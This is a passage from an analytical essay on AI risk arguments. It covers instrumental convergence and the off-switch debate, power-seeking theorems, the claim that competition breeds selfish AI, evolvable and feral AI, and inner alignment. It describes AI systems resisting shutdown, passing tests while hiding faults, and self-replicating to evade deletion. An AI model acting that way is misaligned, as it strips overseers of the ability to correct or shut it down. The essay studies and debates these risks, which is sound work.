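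LeCun and Russell argued about this example publicly after LeCun posted his and Zador's Scientific American essay on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. A commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never addressed the argument that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Russell brought up a version of the coffee robot that can press a button to switch off the human. He said that if pressing the button carries no penalty, the best plan necessarily includes pressing it, however small the chance that the human would interfere. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

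Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent engineers would include a way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine behaved badly, as education and laws do for people.
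4. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a human and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun is right that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has finished its task, but people will also want robots for ongoing tasks, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee all year. Bostrom also noticed that a limited task may not end when it seems to. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that there really are 32, and acquire more resources for the checks, if it had nothing better to do and could get the resources without giving anything up.

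A single robot is vulnerable to physical attack, but that is less reassuring for software, which can copy itself to other computers, as Omohundro expected his chess robot to do. LeCun also gave no evidence that a defending machine would always win. Specialised chess programs beat general-purpose AI models at chess, but in chess both sides know the rules and where the pieces are. A defender might not know a rogue machine's plans or location.

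Most of the discussion was about safeguards. LeCun compared a machine without them to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous, but nobody would build one. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people without teaching it that coffee is not worth a human life. She admitted that aligning machines with human values was still a research problem, but was more optimistic about it than Russell. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release AI before getting it right.

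Russell answered that companies already build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". His main example was social media software that chose posts to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun thought it proved his own, because Facebook had noticed and corrected the problem.

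Both readings are reasonable. The case shows that large companies make this kind of mistake and can correct it when the software doesn't resist. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. But goal preservation is one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, so a machine that understood what its engineers were about to do would have a reason to stop them. LeCun did not explain how the engineers would prevent it from doing so.

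Zador argued instead that people imagine robots killing everyone because humans tend to choose that solution. He estimated that it would be the best plan in almost no realistic scenario, since a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could protect its off switch in many other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around it. Russell replied that he is also trying to prevent robots that nobody can switch off. Zador's point is a good argument against the claim that a self-protecting machine would kill us, but not against the claim that we would lose control of it.

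Bengio then said both sides accepted that a badly chosen objective could lead to dangerous behaviour, but disagreed about whether people could solve that problem reliably enough. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it, while Russell was not. He did not offer the figure as an estimate, but it shows how people who nearly agree about the odds can still disagree about what to do. If failure would kill everyone alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean about 8 million deaths on average.

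LeCun later said that he and Russell perhaps agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought they disagreed about the risk that someone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio still worried that, while the mistakes of weak agents do limited, local damage, those of very powerful ones could threaten a whole society before anyone could react.

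### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, a researcher then trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, later criticised the debate as confused. He thought the participants should have asked how likely it was, given their beliefs about an AI's possible goals, that seeking power would be its best strategy or that it would learn to seek power. Russell had shown at least one case in which a machine should disable the human, and Zador had replied that such cases are rare, but neither had a way to count them.

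In 2021 Turner and colleagues published a theorem that counts them, under certain assumptions. They used the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. Later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

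Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and later choose among three other outcomes. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six of them. In the other 18, the best outcome requires staying on, so an optimal agent does so. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it would accept shutdown in only 1 per cent of cases.

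The theorem extends this reasoning to larger problems with the right kind of symmetry. Roughly, if one action keeps open all the possibilities that another does, or exact equivalents, and others too, then for most reward functions an optimal agent has no reason to prefer the action that keeps fewer open. "Most" means that if you rearrange any reward function's rewards in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many possible reward functions.

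This proves that a preference for staying on can arise without evolution and without anyone rewarding survival. In the small example, it arises because being on leads to several outcomes and being off is only one. But for three reasons, the theorem does not give the probability that a real AI system will seek power.

The theorem treats every arrangement of the rewards alike, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A developer who rewards a system for accepting shutdown is deliberately picking one of the six unusual arrangements. The theorem also describes optimal agents, while training produces systems that are often far from optimal and may not pursue their reward at all. Finally, power in this sense means having options, as a chess player does after avoiding an early exchange of queens, and need not involve ruling over people.

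Later theorems relaxed some of these assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to several kinds of non-optimal agent. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, of Google DeepMind, considered an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training and then meets a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown. They proved that the agent will probably avoid it, but again only under simplifying assumptions about which goals the agent might have learned.

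In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks such theorems provide only limited support for a claim as general as Bostrom's. The theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a total of rewards collected over time, and often a particular kind of world. In one 2016 model, for example, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent decides only how to divide its resources among them.

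### Philosophers' objections

Tarsney tries to prove a more general result. He assumes only that an agent ranks the possible final outcomes in some way and chooses whatever gives the best result on average. He is sceptical of the usual arguments that every highly optimised agent must behave like this, but adopts the assumption because it is standard. He concludes that power, on several definitions, is useful for most possible goals.

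He also finds that unless we know something about an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. Suppose a machine must choose between control of a shipping company and control of a laboratory. Each would allow things that the other would not, so the claim that machines seek power does not predict which one it will choose. The claim is more useful in the extreme case that worries people, where an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because absolute power would let the agent bring about whichever outcome it prefers.

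The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more doubtful and calls his view "instrumental divergence". He also imagines a superintelligence with randomly selected desires. He finds that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more options later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. A tendency may also be too weak to matter. If a machine had 1,000 equally likely plans and a bias doubled the chance of one, that chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

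*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that we don't need to imagine random desires. If a system has to keep going to achieve its goal, the possibility that humans will override it makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. But the paper concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, a 1 per cent chance of being switched off lowers the coffee robot's expected value whether it is fetching coffee or tea, but the robot has a reason to prevent the shutdown only if doing so would reduce that value by less than 0.01.

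Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a more basic step in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal. Philosophers disagree about that account. The obvious one is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is unclear which alternative we should compare it with. Staying on helps the coffee robot achieve its goal if the alternative is being off with no replacement, but not if the alternative is being off while another robot fetches the coffee.

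Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. He separates three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

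Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's chess robot might rob the bank because it cares only about chess. Thorstad argues that people who predict disaster need the last of the three claims, but that their arguments mostly support the first.

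He agrees that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without threatening anybody. A system would want power at humanity's expense only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared about something else so much that it outweighed everything. In the coffee calculation, the first fault is a penalty that is much too small, and the second is a reward that is much too large. The fact that power is useful does not settle whether training could produce either fault.

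Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence would take its instructions too literally. Russell had imagined one that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do the same. It said it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives. This is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do, because describing good behaviour in a conversation is easier than behaving well during a long task. A later section covers tests of how models behave when they face shutdown.

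Thorstad is right that a confident prediction of catastrophe needs a stronger argument than any of these. But a company deciding whether to release a very powerful system has to ask how confident it can be that the system won't seek power. As Tarsney presents the worry, power-seeking might be a default that developers have to train out, and they can't be extremely confident before release that they have succeeded. Thorstad's objections make the default look weaker, but they don't show that developers could be confident of having removed it.

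### Whether AI should have goals

In 2019 Bengio thought it reasonable to hope that people could teach machines good objectives, but by 2026 he preferred not to give the most capable systems goals at all. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he told a research symposium at the summit that advanced AI systems had tried to resist shutdown in controlled experiments, and that instructing them to be helpful and harmless was not enough. He proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world and, like the laws of physics, predict what will happen without having goals or intentions.

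LeCun still wants machines that pursue objectives. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes the systems he hopes to build as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He says that a person could give a target state to a system with a good model of the world, and the system would plan a sequence of actions to reach it. He compares scientists' future relationship with AI to that of a PhD adviser with a student, except that a student is supposed to become independent eventually. He says "we will still be their boss" even if the systems are better than humans at research.

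The two proposals conflict, although LeCun was not replying to Bengio. A system that works out how to reach a target resembles the coffee robot, and if the target doesn't account for its off switch, the system may have a reason to interfere with the switch. LeCun would prevent this with built-in limits. Bengio would remove the reason by building a system that isn't trying to achieve anything and so loses nothing when someone turns it off.

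A practical weakness of Bengio's proposal is that companies want AI that does things, and a very good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action would most probably make a company richer, carry out the answer and ask again, or write a short program to do this automatically. The combined system would then have a goal and a reason to stay switched on, even though the predictor itself had no goal. Bengio has also suggested using Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems and block the dangerous ones. That use would fit better with commercial demand for agents, but it assumes that the agents exist and that the predictor can recognise a dangerous action in time.

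## The argument that competition will breed selfish AI

Even if LeCun or Bengio found a safe way to build very capable AI, other developers would not have to use it. A rival could sell a less safe design that did the job better or more cheaply, and customers might prefer it. Hendrycks (2023) starts from this possibility in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and argues that competition will determine which AI systems spread, by the same process that shaped animals, and that the most successful ones will tend to be selfish.

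### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection can act on things that are not alive. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions, and any population that meets all three will evolve by natural selection, whatever it is made of. In Hendrycks's version they are:

- Variation. Individuals differ from one another.
- Retention. Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness. Some variants spread faster than others.

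Hendrycks's example is web browsers. They had different features, each new version resembled the last, and people downloaded some browsers far more than others. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, the rival that had beaten Internet Explorer.

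He expects AI to meet the conditions just as easily. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users will adapt them to different purposes. Developers retain what worked, reusing successful designs, data and training methods even when they train a new model from scratch. And people will adopt and copy some systems more than others.

Boudry and Friederich accept all this. But the conditions are easy to meet, and shoes and recipes meet them too. Meeting the conditions implies that some traits will spread, but not which ones, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument that the traits will be bad for people.

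### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual spread its own information, often at the expense of others, even if the individual doesn't intend this or feel anything. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that gets into an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass. A grazing animal then eats the ant, and the fluke reaches the animal's liver, where it needs to be. The fluke does this without any ill will towards the ant, and Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly in the same way.

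This definition avoids the charge that he is attributing human feelings to machines, but it is broad. Tractors put farm workers out of work, and farmers bought more tractors. That makes a tractor selfish by this definition, or close to it, yet nobody worries that tractors will take over. The danger Hendrycks describes comes from AI that deceives people, gains power over them and makes itself hard to switch off. He has to show that competition would also produce these much stronger traits.

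### From competition to loss of control

He does so with a scenario, which he calls speculative and far from certain. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour at more and more tasks. Companies and countries that refuse to use it fall behind.
2. After months or years without a serious mistake, checking the AI's work looks like a waste of money, so companies stop. They also give it broader tasks. A company that used to send its AI a detailed brief for each advertisement now tells it to run the whole campaign, and gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire.
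3. Users set different limits. One tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors copy it.
4. Deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power spread for the same reason, because systems with these traits get better results or are harder to remove.
5. AI systems begin to design their own successors, and people lose their influence over what later generations are like.

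In this argument, a system can preserve itself without reasoning about being turned off the way the coffee robot does. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one that is easy to turn off and one that a company has built into everything it does. The company is more likely to turn off the first, so after a while most of the systems still running are the second kind. Some banks still run decades-old software for much the same reason.

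Hendrycks compares AI systems over time as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed when it beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the 2010s, started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. Language models then acquired abilities their developers had not planned or predicted. He argues that at each step developers gave up some understanding and control in return for better performance.

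This history is accurate, but it shows that AI has become harder to understand, not more selfish. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites an argument by Will Rinehart that models have scored better and better on alignment tests because companies compete on alignment too. A model can be harder to understand than its predecessor and still behave better in tests, although the less people understand it, the more they have to rely on those tests.

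### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection also produces cooperation. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for members of their group that have not. Hendrycks therefore considers the main ways cooperation evolves, and concludes that most would make AI systems kind to one another but not to us.

One of them is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives probably carry it too. Under Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads if rb > c, where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the relative gains 3. For full siblings, r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5 and the gene spreads. For first cousins, r is 1/8, so rb is about 0.4 and the gene does not spread. Between a person and an AI system, r is practically zero, so no realistic benefit would be large enough.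 Two copies of the same model are nearly identical, and Hendrycks expects that kin selection, if it operated at all, would make AI systems favour each other.

Reciprocity means helping those who will help in return, or who will at least speak well of the helper. It lasts only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks remarks that people seldom cooperate with ravens, and he thinks very capable AI systems would have about as little use for us as we have for ravens. By the same logic, Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need us. Butler's view fits the present better, since AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and maintenance, but Hendrycks is describing a time when they no longer do.

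He similarly argues that although a group whose members cooperate can beat one whose members don't, a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including people who contributed nothing. He also doubts that more intelligent systems would become more moral in a way that suited us.

Hendrycks's list leaves out at least one possibility. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day form a single "evolutionary individual," according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, which calls the idea speculative. The complex cells of animals and plants arose in a similar way, from an ancient fusion of two microbes. The microbes came to reproduce together, so neither gained much by harming the other. Such a union with humans would give AI a reason to keep us alive. But one of the microbes became the mitochondria,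 which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it, so a partner can survive a merger but lose its independence.

### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich's main criticism is that Lewontin's conditions aren't enough to predict what selection will produce. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how faithfully traits are copied and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Bacteria evolving drug resistance are a typical case of natural selection, while most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply but do not mutate.

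AI development is also far from a typical case of natural selection. An animal gets its genes from its parents, whereas a company can take ideas from any competitor that publishes them. Species usually change by small genetic steps, but engineers can replace an entire design at once. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so variation must come mainly from people changing the model.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether a language model could reproduce itself with variations that its descendants inherit. It could, and selection made the models better at replicating. But a lineage that learned to copy itself perfectly stopped evolving, because selection had no differences left to act on. The models also relied on their surroundings to run and train them, as a virus relies on a cell. So language models can evolve in a Darwinian way, at least when someone provides the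 right conditions.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people, who can think ahead, choose which AI systems to develop and release.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. If it escapes and chooses its own mates, it becomes feral. House cats are in between, since most roam freely and find their own mates.

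Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of their parents' temperament, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But a dog that attacks people usually leaves no puppies, because its owner has it put down or does not breed it. Selection has therefore made many breeds meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI.

By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed on the internet.

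Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks reaches a different conclusion by using "natural selection" in two senses. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI systems will undergo natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. Therefore, AI systems will tend to be selfish.

The first step is true if "natural selection" means anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, but that includes dog breeding, which is a counterexample to the second step. The second step is true of blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing, but if the term has that narrower meaning, AI development is a counterexample to the first step. Hendrycks set this distinction aside in an appendix, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. His critics agree that it doesn't affect whether selection takes place, but it greatly affects the result.

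I find no good answer to this objection in Hendrycks's general argument, but it does not refute a narrower version of that argument. Breeders do not choose every trait they get. Boudry and Friederich mention that new potato varieties have often turned out to be poisonous, though no farmer wanted this. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like best. A company that releases whichever model its users rate most highly could breed flattery in the same way, if users give high ratings to models that agree with them.

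Domesticated also does not mean safe, since some breeders want dangerous dogs, just as armies want lethal weapons.

### Whether markets reward safety

Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves developers little choice, since a company that breeds AI for safety will lose to one that breeds it for profit. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries in which safety improved alongside competition.

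One is aviation, where airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, regulators impose standards, and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The other is nuclear power. Early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, but nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy and including deaths from accidents.

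These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI, because both industries are strictly regulated, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. A plane crash also kills the airline's own customers in public, and investigators can usually find out why it happened. Someone who takes bad advice from an AI system may never find out, and the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the system.

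Boudry and Friederich themselves point out two other differences. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in so many that regulators could hardly list them. Engineers also know how a reactor works, but nobody fully understands what happens inside a large AI model. They argue that neither difference is a reason to expect selfishness in particular. A system with many uses will face many tests, and each one gives people another chance to reject it if it behaves badly. The argument is reasonable if the tests work, though companies may not act on the results. A later section covers some models that companies withheld or withdrew in 2026.

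### How fast a trait could spread

A calculation with invented numbers shows more precisely where the two sides disagree. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems belong to a less constrained variant, which breaks rules when it is unlikely to get caught. It gets slightly better results, so people copy it 5 per cent more than the others in each generation.

At the start there is one copy of the variant for every 99 ordinary systems. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05, so after n generations it is 1.05ⁿ/99. The variant makes up half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives:

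n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

The variant spreads slowly at first. Its share is only about 3 per cent after 25 generations and about 10 per cent after 50. How long the spread takes depends on what counts as a generation. If a company releases a new model every four months, 94 generations take 31 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice, but if a program copies itself every hour, they take less than four days. Hendrycks is mostly thinking of a future in which AI systems design their successors very quickly, while Boudry and Friederich are mostly thinking of companies releasing products.

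If people find and remove a proportion r of the variant in each generation, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − r). The variant becomes rarer if this is less than 1, which happens when r is more than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8 per cent. If people removed 10 per cent, the ratio would fall by 5.5 per cent a generation.

This result favours Boudry and Friederich, since catching one in twenty each time would be enough. But this works only if people target the variant. If they scrapped 10 per cent of all AI systems at random, both kinds would shrink by the same proportion and the variant's share would grow as fast as before. People must therefore be able to tell the two kinds apart, and must want to remove the one that gets better results.

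Developers can also change a system instead of removing it. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for Lewontin's conditions, allows for this. It splits the change in a trait's average value into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first part is selection, the tendency of individuals with the trait to leave more copies. In the example, it raises the variant's share from 1 to about 1.05 per cent in the first generation. The second part covers differences between an original and its copies (Δz), which are zero in the example because the copies are exact. They would seldom be zero in real AI development, because developers retrain a model before releasing the next version. If retraining turned 5 per cent of the variant's copies back into ordinary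 systems each generation, the variant would stop spreading.

### Deception and detection

Hendrycks's most serious worry is that AI systems could evolve to pass the tests without having the qualities the tests are meant to reward. He compares them to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests, so regulators rewarded cars that weren't clean.

Suppose that inspectors catch 20 per cent of the unconstrained variant in each generation, but only 1 per cent of a form that behaves well during tests. The open form shrinks relative to ordinary systems, because 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84. The concealed form grows, because 1.05 × 0.99 is about 1.04. If it starts at 1 per cent, it will be as common as ordinary systems after about 119 generations. The inspectors would catch fewer and fewer systems over that time and might conclude that the tests were working.

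Hendrycks thinks something like this happened in humans. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they are likely to be caught.

Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument is circular. An AI system that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, with developers never responding effectively, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect that.

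The charge of circularity is fair where a system plans its deception, but selection can also favour concealment that nobody planned. A green tree pit viper looks like a vine, and birds land near it, though no snake planned the resemblance. Similarly, a model might behave better in tests only because the test questions resemble its training examples. Inspectors would then keep that model and reject others that were no worse but whose faults were easier to see.

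Selfishness might also first arise in some other way. A system might work out that staying switched on would help with its task, as Omohundro expects, or it might acquire a bad goal by accident in training. Competition would then only have to spread an existing trait. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because natural selection would not have produced the selfishness, though they admit that this would be little comfort to the victims.

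### The 2026 dispute about evolvable AI

On 20 April 2026 PNAS published a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved, they warned that "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that AI has already become feral, but they think it is getting close, and that domestication is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suggest.

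Their main objection is that developers select AI for intelligence, whereas farmers breed animals for traits that do not affect the farmer's control over them, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk. People control animals largely by being more intelligent than they are. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can act only on the board, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect companies to build systems that understand what they are and how they affect the world.

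The three also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can download, alter and copy an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal settings. Boudry replies that thousands of people also bred dogs and medieval crops without a common plan. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish. That seems right, but the danger doesn't require all of them to be selfish. One lineage that copied itself well and resisted removal could be enough, and having more breeders makes it more likely that one of them is careless.

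Müller and his co-authors add that a model may pass through several rounds of selection. Its developer might select for obedience, a social media platform for keeping people's attention, and a criminal for getting past filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, but he compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. The fault would lie with people seeking profit, not with blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but regulators would still have to deal with the resulting systems.

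They also disagree about how to classify a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software, uses a language model to make altered versions of them, and tests the results. Because it also improves its own ability to write code, Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its designers chose the tests and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment, so he still considers it a breeding programme. That is clearly correct on his definition, but it may matter less than he thinks, because people could keep control of the tests long after they stopped understanding the agents that passed them.

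Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a model did something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, but a million tasks after release would produce about 100 disasters. *Reply to Boudry* also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, which a later section examines.

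The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, quoting the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. But Müller and colleagues go further than the passage they quote, saying that the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Applied literally, this would justify almost any restriction on AI, however expensive, because some experts consider human extinction possible. The Declaration supports a more modest conclusion, that governments should take cost-effective precautions now.

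Governments would also need to know which systems the precautions apply to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulation. They propose that risk assessments cover a system's ability to evolve and examine both the model and everything around it. A language model that can't copy itself might be able to evolve once someone connects it to tools that copy and modify it.

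### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would favour those best at surviving. These systems would probably resist being switched off and could gravely endanger human societies. These conditions might arise by accident, or somebody might create them deliberately.

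They think that AI beyond human control might not evolve blindly. An intelligent system could plan its successors, as engineers now plan new systems, and they doubt that a superintelligence would leave its own future to trial and error. This is not very reassuring, since the result would then depend on the system's goals. Hendrycks, however, argues that if there are several such systems and they can edit their own values, those that come to value their own spread above everything else will displace the rest, so planning would not free the systems from competition.

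Feral AI might start out tame. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, which descend from animals people bred, are still more likely to lick a person than bite one. But how long the systems stayed tame would depend on how fast they reproduced.

In his 2026 essay, Boudry goes further than the earlier paper by saying that feral AI will plausibly appear at some point. He agrees with Müller and his co-authors that it would be hard to eradicate, because each attempt would select for systems that can evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders delete 90 per cent of the copies in each generation, and that one copy in a million is a variant that escapes half of these deletions. Then 55 per cent of the variant's copies survive each generation, compared with 10 per cent of the others. If the survivors copied themselves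 fast enough to avoid dying out, the variant would outnumber all the others within nine generations.

Even so, Boudry does not expect a catastrophe. The closest thing to feral AI today is the computer virus, and some viruses already alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have kept up with them for decades, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. He also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

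He notes one exception in a footnote: humans drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. This is the closest example to what Hendrycks fears, because humans were far more intelligent than the animals they hunted. Boudry answers that mammoths had no one to defend them, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. That would protect us only if the domesticated systems were about as capable as the feral ones and remained obedient while people made them that capable. Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents in any case, as do Müller and his co-authors.

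## The argument that training produces goals nobody chose

Hendrycks expects natural selection to act on AI systems themselves. Other writers use evolution only as an example of how training can go wrong, and their argument would apply even to an AI system with no competitors.

Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, yet very few people try to leave as many as they can. People want food, sex and status, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably, and many use contraception. Similarly, developers who reward a system for one thing may get a system that pursues something else that happened to accompany the reward during training.

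This argument predicts that training will produce unintended goals, but not that those goals will be aggressive. An unintended goal could be as harmless as a liking for bright colours. It becomes dangerous only if the system also has some reason to come into conflict with people. Omohundro claims that almost any goal provides one, because it gives a machine reason to gather resources and stay switched on.

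### Bottle caps, brains and red doors

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its best-known technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by an internal standard. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most living things, such as plants, aren't optimisers either, because they only follow rules that evolution gave them. But humans make plans, so evolution, which is a search process, produced a second one, the human brain, with its own aims.

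Machine learning could also produce goals nobody chose. The training software searches for a model that scores well, and the model it finds might plan towards some goal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a score that captures what the developers want, which Facebook failed to do when it rewarded clicks. Inner alignment means getting a model that pursues that score rather than some other goal.

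They illustrate the second problem with a maze in which a system gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so a system that heads for doors and one that heads for red things get the same reward. If someone moves the system to a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to the doors, or it might skilfully find its way to the red objects.

In a footnote to the paper, the researchers call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny, though they think it shows, to some extent, that such a mismatch can happen.

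### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the comparison more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of AI for two decades. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot put a motive directly into a model. They can only reward its behaviour.
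2. Many different motives would produce the behaviour they reward.
3. Nobody can predict which of these motives the model will end up with.
4. Once the model is powerful enough to change its surroundings, it will pursue those motives in ways that never came up in training.
5. Almost none of the possible motives would leave room for people.

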